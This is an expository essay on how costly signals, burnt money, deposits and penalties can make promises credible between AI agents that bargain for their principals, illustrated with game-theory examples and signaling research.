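# Costly signals and burnt resources as commitment devices among AI agents

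## Why spending something might make a promise believable

A commitment device is anything an agent does now that changes what it will later do, or what others can be sure it will do. Many involve giving something up. A negotiator may destroy money in front of the other side, lock it in a deposit, or sign a contract with a penalty clause, hoping the other side will believe a promise or threat it would otherwise ignore. Economists and political scientists have studied such moves since the 1950s, mostly with buyers, firms and governments in mind. Software that bargains and pays on someone's behalf can now make the same moves.

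An AI agent is a system, often built on a language model, that negotiates, pays and acts for someone else. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, call whoever deploys the agent its principal, which may be a consumer or a firm. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, with a budget of $100, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their humans for approval. Commercial products are moving the same way. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets personal agents buy from retailers and settle parking tickets, and a demonstration in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. When a firm delegates to an agent, the agent's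 offers and acceptances directly determine the firm's contract terms, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out.

The deals in Anthropic's office were easy to trust because the people on both sides were colleagues and the company had promised that the goods would change hands. Two agents that meet only once, acting for principals who have never heard of each other, have neither of these reasons to trust a deal.

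### The commitment problem in two games

Economists study promises and threats using games, which are simplified situations where each player's result depends on both players' choices. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Two AI agents that have agreed to swap datasets are in this position if each can send either the real data or a worthless file. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

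| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Defecting is therefore A's best response, the choice that gets a player the most given what the other does, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which leaves both players with 1 when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

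In the second game, chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Two agents bidding for the same delivery slot might play the same game if neither gets the slot when both insist.

| Chicken | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here a player does better by standing firm against an opponent who yields (5 rather than 3) and by yielding to one who stands firm (1 rather than 0). In two equilibria, one player stands firm and the other yields, and each player prefers the one where the other yields. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, each standing firm two times in three. They then collide in four cases out of nine, and each averages only 5/3.

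Talking beforehand does not solve either problem. Cheap talk is communication that does not lower the sender's payoff, does not bind anyone, and cannot be checked by an outsider. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has reason to announce that it will cooperate whether or not it means to, because a defector gets a payoff of 5 if its partner trusts it and cooperates. In chicken, both players would like to announce that they will stand firm, so neither announcement is very credible.

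A promise or threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time comes. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's promise to cooperate is not credible because A would gain 2 by breaking it, getting 5 from a trusting partner instead of 3. In chicken, A's threat to stand firm is not credible because, if B also stands firm, A would gain 1 by backing down, getting 1 instead of 0. The commitment problem is this gap between what a player wants others to believe it will do and what it will later have reason to do.

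People often close the gap with reputation. The economist Thomas Schelling (discussed below) thought pledging one's reputation was a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. But it works only if the same party is around for later dealings and others see what it did. AI agents may not meet these conditions. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, argue that others can treat an AI agent's assurances only as cheap talk, because anyone running such agents can start and terminate them at will, and a stable reputation may never form.

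Wyse and colleagues built a board game for language-model agents around this difficulty. Two players cross a four-by-four board, paying a colored chip for each square they enter, and each lacks the color that the other holds. Under one version of the rules, a player promises to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing enforces the promise. A player who reaches the goal scores 5 points for every chip it still holds, so once its partner has paid for the moves it needed, the player scores more by keeping its chips than by honoring the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma spread over time, and it resembles many ordinary business deals, in which one side pays early and the other delivers late.

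### Gaining by losing a choice

Most later work on commitment rests on the idea, set out in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a short later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling says the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a founding text of game theory, rather than the book itself.

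Schelling's example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would refuse to buy it. The seller can see this, and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet makes every price above $16,000 worse for the buyer, but he gains because he no longer ends up paying one.

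Chicken works the same way. If A visibly loses the ability to yield, B can get 1 by yielding or 0 by refusing, so B yields. A gets 5 just by removing one of its own options. In *National Security Strategy*, a lecture on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) distinguishes between acquiring credibility by reducing one's freedom of action, as the driver who can no longer swerve does, and by manipulating one's future payoffs, as the buyer does with his bet.

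The tactic works only if the other side sees and understands the commitment; otherwise, as Schelling put it, the device is a needless surrender of flexibility. The commitment must also come before the other side makes its own. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, each signing a binding final offer before the other's arrives. Both are then stuck in incompatible positions. The equivalent in chicken is a collision, where each player gets 0.

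In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that commits to cooperate unconditionally gives the other a reason to defect, which earns the defector 5 and leaves the committed player with 0. A needs to be able to promise that it will cooperate if B cooperates and defect if B defects. B can then move first, and it cooperates because that earns it 3 rather than 1. Schelling compared this ability to a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which the corporation would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. He also noted that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain. An AI agent is in much the same position if it has no assets of its own and the other side cannot identify its principal.

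A buyer can also commit to a price by negotiating through an agent with limited authority. In another version of Schelling's house sale, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent cannot go higher. An AI agent with a fixed spending cap has the same advantage, but only if the seller can verify the cap, since any agent could claim to have one.

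Schelling also saw a weakness in the bet. The seller could find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet would only transfer money from one person to another, and people can renegotiate a transfer when both gain from it. If the money would be destroyed instead, the seller would have nobody to buy off. This is one attraction of slashing, the automatic destruction or seizure of a deposit when a rule is found to be broken.

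### What burning money leaves unchanged

If giving things up can make an agent believable, the simplest course would seem to be to give something up at once. Burning money means destroying or wasting a resource in view of others, with no refund whatever happens next. Suppose that A burns an amount *b* before a prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner who cooperates, A now gets 3 − *b* by cooperating and 5 − *b* by defecting. Against a partner who defects, it gets −*b* by cooperating and 1 − *b* by defecting. The temptation to defect on a cooperating partner is

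(5 − *b*) − (3 − *b*) = 2,

exactly what it was before, and it stays at 2 whether A burns a penny or a fortune. Chicken gives the same result. Against an opponent who stands firm, A gets −*b* by standing firm and 1 − *b* by yielding, so it still prefers to yield by 1. A has made itself poorer and has no more reason to keep its word.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilizing troops, and ties hands by arranging to suffer a cost later if he fails to follow through. In Fearon's account, a pure sunk cost doesn't change the value of fighting relative to giving way.

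A past cost can still matter, but only by informing others. The payoffs in the tables may not describe a particular agent, because its principal may have told it to honor every agreement or may have other business that cheating would spoil. The partner cannot see the agent's type, meaning what it privately is or wants. But the partner can infer the type from whether the agent burns money, even though the burning changes nobody's incentives. This works only if reliable agents would burn money in circumstances where cheats would not.

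The alternative is to make the loss depend on what A does later. If A will lose more than 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, A is no longer tempted to defect, and the partner does not need to know A's type. In chicken, a loss of more than 1 for yielding is enough to make the threat believable.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in both timing and conditionality. An agent bears a sunk cost early, whatever it does afterwards, but bears a tied-hands cost late and only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of threats between states, pointed out that timing and conditionality can vary separately, which yields two further kinds of cost. Each cell below gives one of Quek's four kinds and a form it could take for an AI agent.

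| | The agent pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the agent keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays now | Sunk cost: burnt tokens | Reducible cost: a refundable deposit |
| The agent pays later | Installment cost: running costs | Tied-hands cost: a penalty for breach |

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference between the columns. Suppose A has promised to cooperate, B will cooperate, and the cost is 3 in each case, with the deposit refunded in full if A keeps its promise.

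| Cost of 3 | A's payoff if it cooperates | A's payoff if it defects | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 0 | 2 | Defect |
| Installment | 0 | 2 | Defect |
| Reducible | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Tied-hands | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |

Deposits and penalties give identical payoffs here, but penalties are harder to collect in practice. A deposit is paid in advance, while a penalty must be collected afterwards from an agent that may have no money left or may no longer be running. Wyse and colleagues could avoid this problem because they controlled the scoring. In one of their contract designs, a player that cannot hand over a chip it has pledged immediately receives a score of 0. Outside a laboratory, a penalty's effectiveness depends on how reliably it can be enforced.

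Reducible costs were the only kind that raised perceived credibility even at low levels in Quek's survey experiments. Quek's category includes deposits and any other early payment that makes it cheaper to follow through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed. Similarly, an AI agent that has bought non-refundable computing time for a promised job has already paid part of the cost of keeping its promise. This strengthens its incentive to do the job by at most the amount it has prepaid, and not at all if it can use the computing time just as well for something else.

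Installment costs are harder to classify. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it, which he estimates at roughly $260 million a year, is an installment cost. Some installment costs are unavoidable, for example when dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it. Others continue only as long as the payer chooses. An agent that rents a server to show that it will be around next month can usually cancel the rental, so its promise to keep paying needs its own commitment device. Quek observes that installment costs can in this way create the problem that tying hands solves.

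On the arithmetic alone, an agent making a promise should prefer the right-hand column, and Fearon advised leaders to tie their hands rather than sink costs where they could. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments mostly do the opposite. Their alliance treaties contain flexible language that lets them stay out of a war without breaking the treaty, and they would rather spend money in advance than give up the freedom to avoid the wrong war. Reiter limits the claim to commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and expects people in other settings to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. Flexibility is worth very little to an agent selling a used bicycle, but far more to one that controls a large sum or whose principal may have given it the wrong instructions. Such an agent might prefer to burn money and stay free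 to change course. But it would also be free to defect, which is still worth 2, so burning money can persuade a partner only if a cheat would not have been willing to burn the same amount.

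## Burnt resources as evidence of what an agent wants

Whether a cheat would burn as much as an honest agent depends on what each would lose and gain by doing so. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for the labor market, where an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 for the employer and the other produces 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive workers only *y*/2.

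Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *k* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker does better without education if 2 − *k* is below 1. A more productive worker does better with it if 2 − *k*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold whenever *k* is between 1 and 2. After hiring, the employer finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones, so it has no reason to change its wages. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently, so their actions reveal their types.

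Spence had in mind people who look for work too rarely to build up a reputation, and he thought the costs of signaling replaced reputation. That makes his model a natural starting point for AI agents that meet only once. But signaling can leave even the people who signal worse off. If nobody could signal and the two groups were the same size, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. In the separating equilibrium the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 2 − *k*/2, so both groups are worse off whenever *k* is above 1. A more productive worker who stopped signaling would do even worse, because the employer would then pay that worker only 1.

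### The separating condition

Spence's signal works because education costs the less productive workers more. Burning money lacks this feature. As Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, points out, its cost does not vary with the sender's type. If honest agents and cheats lose the same amount, any difference in their behavior has to come from what they gain when others believe them. A burn of *b* separates them if

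exploiter's gain from trust < *b* < honest agent's gain from trust.

If *b* is below this range, the exploiter burns too. If it is above the range, nobody burns.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, no burn can separate an honest agent from an exploiter. The honest agent cooperates with any partner that trusts it, and the exploiter always defects. If the partner distrusts the agent, both sides defect and get 1. If the partner trusts it, the honest agent gets 3 and the exploiter gets 5. Trust is therefore worth 2 to the honest agent and 4 to the exploiter, so a burn would have to be below 2 for the honest agent to gain from it and above 4 to deter the exploiter. Only the exploiter could gain from a burn of 3. Partners who understood this would distrust anyone who burnt 3, and then the exploiter would have no reason to burn either.

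Repeated interaction can reverse the order. Suppose the agent and its partner play five rounds, and the partner defects in every round after the agent first defects.

| Total over five rounds | Honest agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Partner trusts it at the start | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 + 4 × 1 = 9 |
| Partner distrusts it throughout | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Gain from trust | 10 | 4 |

Any burn between 4 and 10 now separates the honest agent from the exploiter. With a burn of 6, the honest agent ends up with 9, more than the 5 it would get without trust. The exploiter would end up with 3, so it keeps its money and takes the 5.

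The exploiter in the table defects at the first opportunity. A more patient one could cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, for a total of 17. Its gain from trust would be 12, more than the honest agent's 10, so it would again be willing to burn more than the honest agent. This plan works only if the exploiter knows which round is the last. If business continues after each round with probability 4/5, it still lasts five rounds on average, and the expected gains are still 10 for the honest agent and 4 for the exploiter that defects immediately. But an exploiter that waits before defecting now expects to gain less than 10, however long it waits. It does best by never defecting, which makes it as good a partner as an honest agent.

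In this game, a burn can reveal how long an agent expects to stay. An operator who plans to shut an agent down after one job gains only 4 from the partner's trust, however many rounds the partner was hoping for, so the operator will not burn 6 to get it.

### Gifts at the start of a relationship

Camerer (1988), in *Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols*, explains gift-giving in much the same way, modeling gifts as a signal of how much a person intends to invest in a relationship later. Inefficient gifts can be better signals than efficient ones because a custom of giving cash would attract people who wanted only the cash, while gifts they could not use would give them no reason to start a relationship. Burnt money is the extreme case of an inefficient gift, since no one receives it.

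Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, modeled gift giving as a product of evolution. They found that gifts at the beginning of a relationship can lead to trust and cooperation, even if the gifts themselves are useless. The prisoner's dilemma gives an idea of how. Suppose an agent can defect, drop its partner and find a new one who knows nothing of its past. The old partner's distrust then does it no harm, and it can earn 5 in every round instead of 3. Now suppose every new partner expects the agent to burn *b* first. Defecting still gains 2 today, but there is a 4/5 chance of another round, and the agent must burn *b* again before playing it. The agent therefore loses by defecting if 4/5 × *b* is more than 2, which means *b* is above 2.5.

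The agent stays honest to keep its partner, because finding a new one would mean burning resources again. This could be useful among AI agents, because each new identity requires a burn and no one has to remember the old ones. The drawback is that honest newcomers have to burn resources too.

### The handicap principle and its critics

Two years after Spence's article, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that peacocks grow long, colorful tails because the tails are a handicap. A male that survives despite this burden must be healthy, so females can rely on the display. Zahavi later argued that any signal between animals is reliable only if it handicaps the animal that sends it. Most biologists accepted this handicap principle after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to support it.

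Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misread Grafen's model. In that model, an extra bit of display costs a weak male more than a strong one, and each male displays as much as is worthwhile for him. Natural selection then favors efficient signals, and waste has no special role. They add that later theory shows the costs honest signalers bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that differences in either benefits or costs can keep signals honest. In the five-round game, for example, the burn costs both agents the same and only their gains differ.

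The same game shows why the honest agent doesn't need to lose anything for its signal to work. Suppose someone returned the 6 to any agent that had cooperated in all five rounds. The exploiter, which defects at once, would still lose 6 to gain 4, so it would still stay away, while the honest agent would get its 6 back. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of models that the size of honest signalers' losses doesn't affect whether honesty is stable, and that these losses can be zero or even negative. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, emphasized the potential cost of cheating. An agent that watches another destroy a large sum should therefore consider how much a cheat would have lost and gained by doing the same.

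Signals can also be partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a simple signaling game where both full and partial honesty were possible, and found partial honesty far more likely to emerge. In the five-round game, a burn of 3 is too small to deter exploiters if partners always trust whoever burns. But if partners trust a burner only three times in four, an exploiter gains 3 on average, exactly what it burns, so it has no reason to prefer burning. Honest agents gain 7.5 on average, so they still burn. This arrangement can be stable where exploiters are so common that partners are unsure whether to trust even an agent that burns. It needs a smaller burn than full honesty does, but partners sometimes trust an exploiter.

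### Rich cheats and cheap computing

The calculations so far assume that a burn costs every agent the same and that every agent can afford it. If an honest agent has only 3 to spend, it cannot burn 4 or more, and a potential partner that treats the lack of a burn as a sign of dishonesty will wrongly reject it. Every agent in Anthropic's office market had the same budget, but on the open internet an agent may burn nothing because it is poor.

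An exploiter's wealth is less of a problem if it only wants money, because even a rich exploiter has no reason to spend 6 to gain 4. But some exploiters want something else, such as a competitor's confidential data or the collapse of a rival's deal. A wealthy principal may value these at far more than an honest agent could afford to burn, in which case a large burn is as likely to come from an exploiter as from an honest agent.

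Differences in the cost of computing weaken the signal more directly. Suppose agents prove themselves by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the exploiter's cost is a fraction *f* of the honest agent's. The puzzle must cost the honest agent less than 10 and the exploiter more than 4, which is possible only if *f* is above 0.4. An exploiter whose hardware is three times as efficient has an *f* of about 0.33. A puzzle that costs the honest agent 9 costs this exploiter 3, so the exploiter solves it and collects its gain of 4.

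This is the reverse of Spence's labor market, where signaling is cheaper for the better type. Spence noted that an attribute can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because its cost may fall with one ability and be unrelated to another. Solving puzzles is cheapest for whoever has the best hardware and the cheapest electricity, and neither has any obvious connection with keeping promises.

### How people read burnt money

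The separating condition also assumes that the audience can work out what a burn means. Experiments on threats between states suggest that people often do not. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signaling games for real money, online and in a laboratory. Some senders could pay to back up a threat, and in the only separating equilibrium, determined senders would pay and others would not. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since those randomly assigned high resolve paid more often. But receivers were as likely to give way to a costless threat as to one the sender had paid for. Costless threats deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

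For the survey experiments on his four kinds of cost, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. X's signal carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings.

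| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

The threat was clearly more believable with a large sunk cost than with none. A small sunk cost did not make it more believable, and the slight fall from 3.42 to 2.99 could be chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, an idea that goes back to Fearon. The separating condition predicts something similar, because a burn that a bluffer would willingly make is no evidence against bluffing. The rows are harder to compare with each other, because ratings in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45 even though nothing was at stake under any of the four descriptions. The wording alone must therefore have had a large effect. Respondents also weren't told what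 X stood to gain, and without that nobody can say how large a burn needs to be.

Politicians may be more receptive to these signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the members judged another side to be. Members differed widely in how credible they found such signals, and these differences were related to their views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. An agent that burns money therefore depends on how its particular audience interprets the act. All of these audiences were human, and an AI agent that observes a burn may need explicit instructions on what to infer from it.

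### Burning money while talking

Agents usually talk while they spend, and the two can work together. In the standard model of cheap talk, the sender knows something the receiver would like to know, but always wants a somewhat higher response than the receiver would choose. Suppose a contractor's agent knows the size of a job, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the client sets the budget. The client's ideal budget equals the size of the job, and the contractor's ideal is 0.1 higher. Each side loses the square of the distance between the budget and its ideal. The client cannot believe an exact figure, because the agent would always add a little. The agent can credibly say only whether the size is above or below 0.3.

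In 2000, the political economists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added burnt money to this model and showed that the sender can reveal everything by burning some. In the example, the agent reveals the exact size of the job by burning 0.2 times that size. Exaggerating slightly would gain the contractor 0.2 for each unit added to the budget, but the extra burn cancels this gain. Counting the burn, however, the contractor loses 0.11 on average, compared with about 0.09 if its agent said nothing and about 0.04 if the agent said only "above" or "below".

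Kartik found a mistake in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. They had claimed that a sender can always use burning to reveal the highest types exactly while keeping all its cheap-talk messages for the rest. Kartik showed that the sender may have to give up one of those messages, though full revelation is still possible. He also proved their conjecture that as the most a sender can burn shrinks toward zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk alone. An agent that can burn only a little can therefore communicate almost nothing more than it could by talk alone.

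### Rules fixed before the agent knows its type

Even a small burn can reveal a lot if the sender has committed in advance to a rule for when it will burn. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a defender that holds something valuable and a challenger that may attack. A defender with high resolve would fight back, while one with low resolve would give way. The challenger does not know which type it faces. The defender can burn money in public before the challenger decides whether to attack.

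In one of their numerical examples, the prize is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and two in five challengers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. An unresolved defender therefore expects to gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by passing for a resolved one. If the defender chooses its burn after learning its own resolve, a resolved defender has to burn 0.32 to rule out imitation, which is the smallest burn that satisfies the separating condition.

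Suppose the defender instead publishes a binding rule before it learns how resolved it will be, such as burning 0.1 if its resolve is high and nothing if it is low. An unresolved defender would then like to burn 0.1 to pass as resolved, but the rule forbids it. Because the rule prevents imitation, the burn no longer has to be large enough to discourage it, so the defender chooses the smallest amount that the challenger can tell apart from zero.

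The defender can save even more by choosing which type burns. Suppose it expects to be resolved four times in five. Without a rule, it burns 0.32 when resolved, or 0.256 on average. A rule under which the resolved type burns 0.1 lowers the average to 0.08. If the unresolved type burns 0.1 instead, the average is only 0.02, and the challenger learns just as much. Sawada and colleagues show that the best rule assigns the burn to whichever type is less likely, so when high resolve is more likely than not, burning money signals low resolve.

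A rule of this kind can also work in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where exploiters gain more than honest agents from voluntarily burning resources to win trust. Suppose one agent in five is honest. A partner that trusts an unknown agent expects 1/5 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, so it trusts nobody and every agent gets 1. A developer could release an agent whose code burns a penny if its principal has told it to keep agreements, and nothing otherwise. Partners would trust the agents that burnt. Ignoring the pennies, honest agents would get 3 and exploiters 1, an average of 1.4.

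The developer could do better with a less truthful rule. Suppose the code also burns a penny for half of the exploiters, chosen at random. One burner in three is now honest. A partner that trusts a burner expects 1/3 × 3 = 1, the same as it gets by refusing, so it loses nothing by trusting. The developer's agents now average 3, because many exploiters collect 5, and the partner gains nothing from the signal. Sawada and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the defender's payoff rises at an increasing rate as the challenger becomes more certain of the defender's resolve, which makes full disclosure the defender's best rule. Where that assumption fails, partners need to read the rule before they can conclude anything from the burn.

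### Burning through a mediator

These rules act directly on the agent's type. Often only the principal knows the type, so a program must rely on the principal's report. Liu and Yu (2026) studied this case in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*. The sender first sets up a mediator that receives the sender's private report, passes a message to the receiver, and burns some of the sender's money according to fixed rules. The sender cannot change the rules afterwards but can lie in its report.

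The running example is a salesman who earns a commission of 1 on every sale, whatever the quality of the product. The product costs 5, and is worth 10 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If one product in three is good, the buyer expects a value of about 3.3 and refuses to buy, whatever the salesman says. Burning money voluntarily does not help him either. He would earn the same commission on a bad product, so a burn proves quality only if it uses up the whole commission.

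With a mediator that can burn up to 2, he can do better. The best rules for him are as follows.

| Salesman's report | Mediator's message | Probability | Burnt | Salesman's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "Buy" | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | "Certainly good" | 1/3 | 2 | −1 |
| Bad | "Buy" | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | "Bad" | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting "good" earns the salesman 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and reporting "bad" also earns him 1/3, so he has no reason to lie. A buyer who sees "Buy" knows that half of such products are good, so their average value is 5, just enough to justify the price. The salesman now averages 1/3 instead of nothing, even though the mediator sometimes destroys twice his commission. The occasional large burn deters him from calling every product good, which makes the ordinary "Buy" message believable.

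If *m* is the share of good products (below one half) and *C* is the most that the mediator can burn, the salesman's best average payoff is

(*C* − 1)*m* / (*C*(1 − *m*) − *m*)

when *C* is more than 1, and zero otherwise. With one good product in three, the payoff rises toward 1/2 as the budget grows. A salesman who could commit to the whole process, including a truthful report, would get 2/3 without burning anything. Liu and Yu conclude that burning is useful at intermediate levels of commitment. With no commitment it uses up whatever it gains, and with full commitment it is unnecessary. It also requires capital, because the salesman has to put more at risk than he can earn from the sale.

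The result depends on the salesman wanting the same thing whatever he knows. Liu and Yu give a counterexample in which a buyer values a product at either 1 or 2 and wants the seller to charge 1 rather than 2. If more than half of buyers value it at 2, no mediator that burns money can bring the price down. The seller would lower the price only for buyers who value the product at 1, but they gain nothing from the discount because they still pay all that the product is worth to them. The buyers who would burn money for a discount are the ones the seller wants to charge 2. The same problem arises in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

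### Why software might keep such rules better than people

Sawada and colleagues suggest that governments could use laws or automated systems to bind themselves to a rule for burning resources. DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, is a partial precedent because it ties levels of threat to predetermined actions that are costly and visible. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that keeping bombers on alert was using up many spare parts.

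The rule has to be set before the agent knows what it wants, which is easier with software than with people or governments. They usually know what they want by the time anyone asks them to commit, whereas a developer can fix an AI agent's program before any principal has given it instructions. Liu and Yu's mediator could be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers) and carries out its terms automatically. The fees for running the contract, or tokens that it passes to customers, could serve as the burn. The contract would not need information about a product's quality, because its rules already remove the salesman's reason to lie.

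If the agent's type lies in instructions that the program reads, the program can apply a rule like Sawada and colleagues'. But a principal could write honest instructions and overrule them later. The instructions are then only a report, and the burns have to be large enough to discourage lying, as in Liu and Yu's model. An operator could also run the agent privately, see whether it would burn resources, and restart it with different instructions if the result was unwelcome.

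The rules that burn the least money are especially easy to fake. When most agents are honest, the least wasteful rule has dishonest agents burn money and honest ones do nothing. But an agent that never installed the rule, or that has run out of money, also does nothing. Before a partner can treat the absence of a burn as evidence of honesty, it has to check that the agent was running the published program and had enough money for the burn.

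## The option to burn money before a game

Burning money can reveal what an agent plans to do, as well as its type. Two agents may know each other's payoffs exactly and still not know what the other will do next, which is a problem in any game with several equilibria. Suppose agents A and B must settle on a data format. A prefers format X and B prefers format Y, but each would rather use the other's preferred format than fail to match. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes.

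| Battle of the sexes | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Y | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose X and another in which both choose Y. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses its own favorite with probability 5/6. The players then fail to match with probability 13/18, and each has an expected payoff of only 5/6.

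Now suppose A could get a guaranteed 2 by staying out of the game. If A plays anyway, B can infer that A will choose X, because Y would give A at most 1. B then does best by choosing X too. The game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens used this example to illustrate forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next from what it has just given up. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, Eric van Damme (2002) describes it as interpreting a rational player's past actions, whenever possible, as part of a plan that is best overall. Backward induction, by contrast, assumes that players look only to the future.

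### Winning with an unused option

An agent with no outside offer to turn down can burn money instead. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) describes a case where A can burn 2 in front of B before they play the battle of the sexes. If A does so, they play this game.

| After A burns 2 | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
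| A chooses Y | −2, 0 | −1, 5 |

A strategy here is a complete plan. A's strategy covers whether to burn and which format to choose, and B's covers how to respond if A burns and if it does not. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case. Ben-Porath and Dekel use iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, which means removing the dominated strategies, checking whether any of the remaining ones have become dominated, and repeating until no dominated strategies remain.

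| Step | Deleted strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A burns, then chooses Y | This pays at most −1, while choosing Y without burning pays at least 0 |
| 2 | B responds to a burn with Y | After a burn A will choose X, so B gets 1 from X and 0 from Y |
| 3 | A does not burn, then chooses Y | This pays at most 1, while burning and choosing X now guarantees 3 |
| 4 | B responds to no burn with Y | A will now choose X even if it does not burn |
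| 5 | A burns, then chooses X | This pays 3, while choosing X without burning now pays 5 |

A keeps its money, both agents choose X, and A gets 5. A gets its favorite outcome only because B knows that A could have burnt 2. Van Damme had independently found a similar example in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (1988).

The second step needs weak dominance because B's response to a burn makes no difference if A never burns. B must therefore decide what a burn would mean even though it will not see one. But if B follows the argument to the end, it expects A not to burn, so an actual burn would show that A had not followed the same argument. B can still rely on the first step, which assumes only that A would not throw money away for nothing. Ben-Porath and Dekel also mention the economist Ariel Rubinstein's more basic concern that people do not see burning money as relevant to the game.

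Their Proposition 1 extends the example to any two-player game with finitely many strategies that meets two conditions. A must strictly prefer one outcome to all others, and B's strategy in that outcome must be B's only best response to A's strategy. Suppose A can burn any whole-number multiple of a small amount ε that is less than the gap between A's best and next-best payoffs. Iterated deletion then leaves a single outcome, in which A burns nothing and gets its favorite result. The proof requires each round of deletion to remove all the weakly dominated strategies of at least one player. Shimoji (2002) showed in *On forward induction in money-burning games* that extensive-form rationalizability gives the same unique outcome. Under that method, players treat each other as rational for as long as the moves they have seen allow it.

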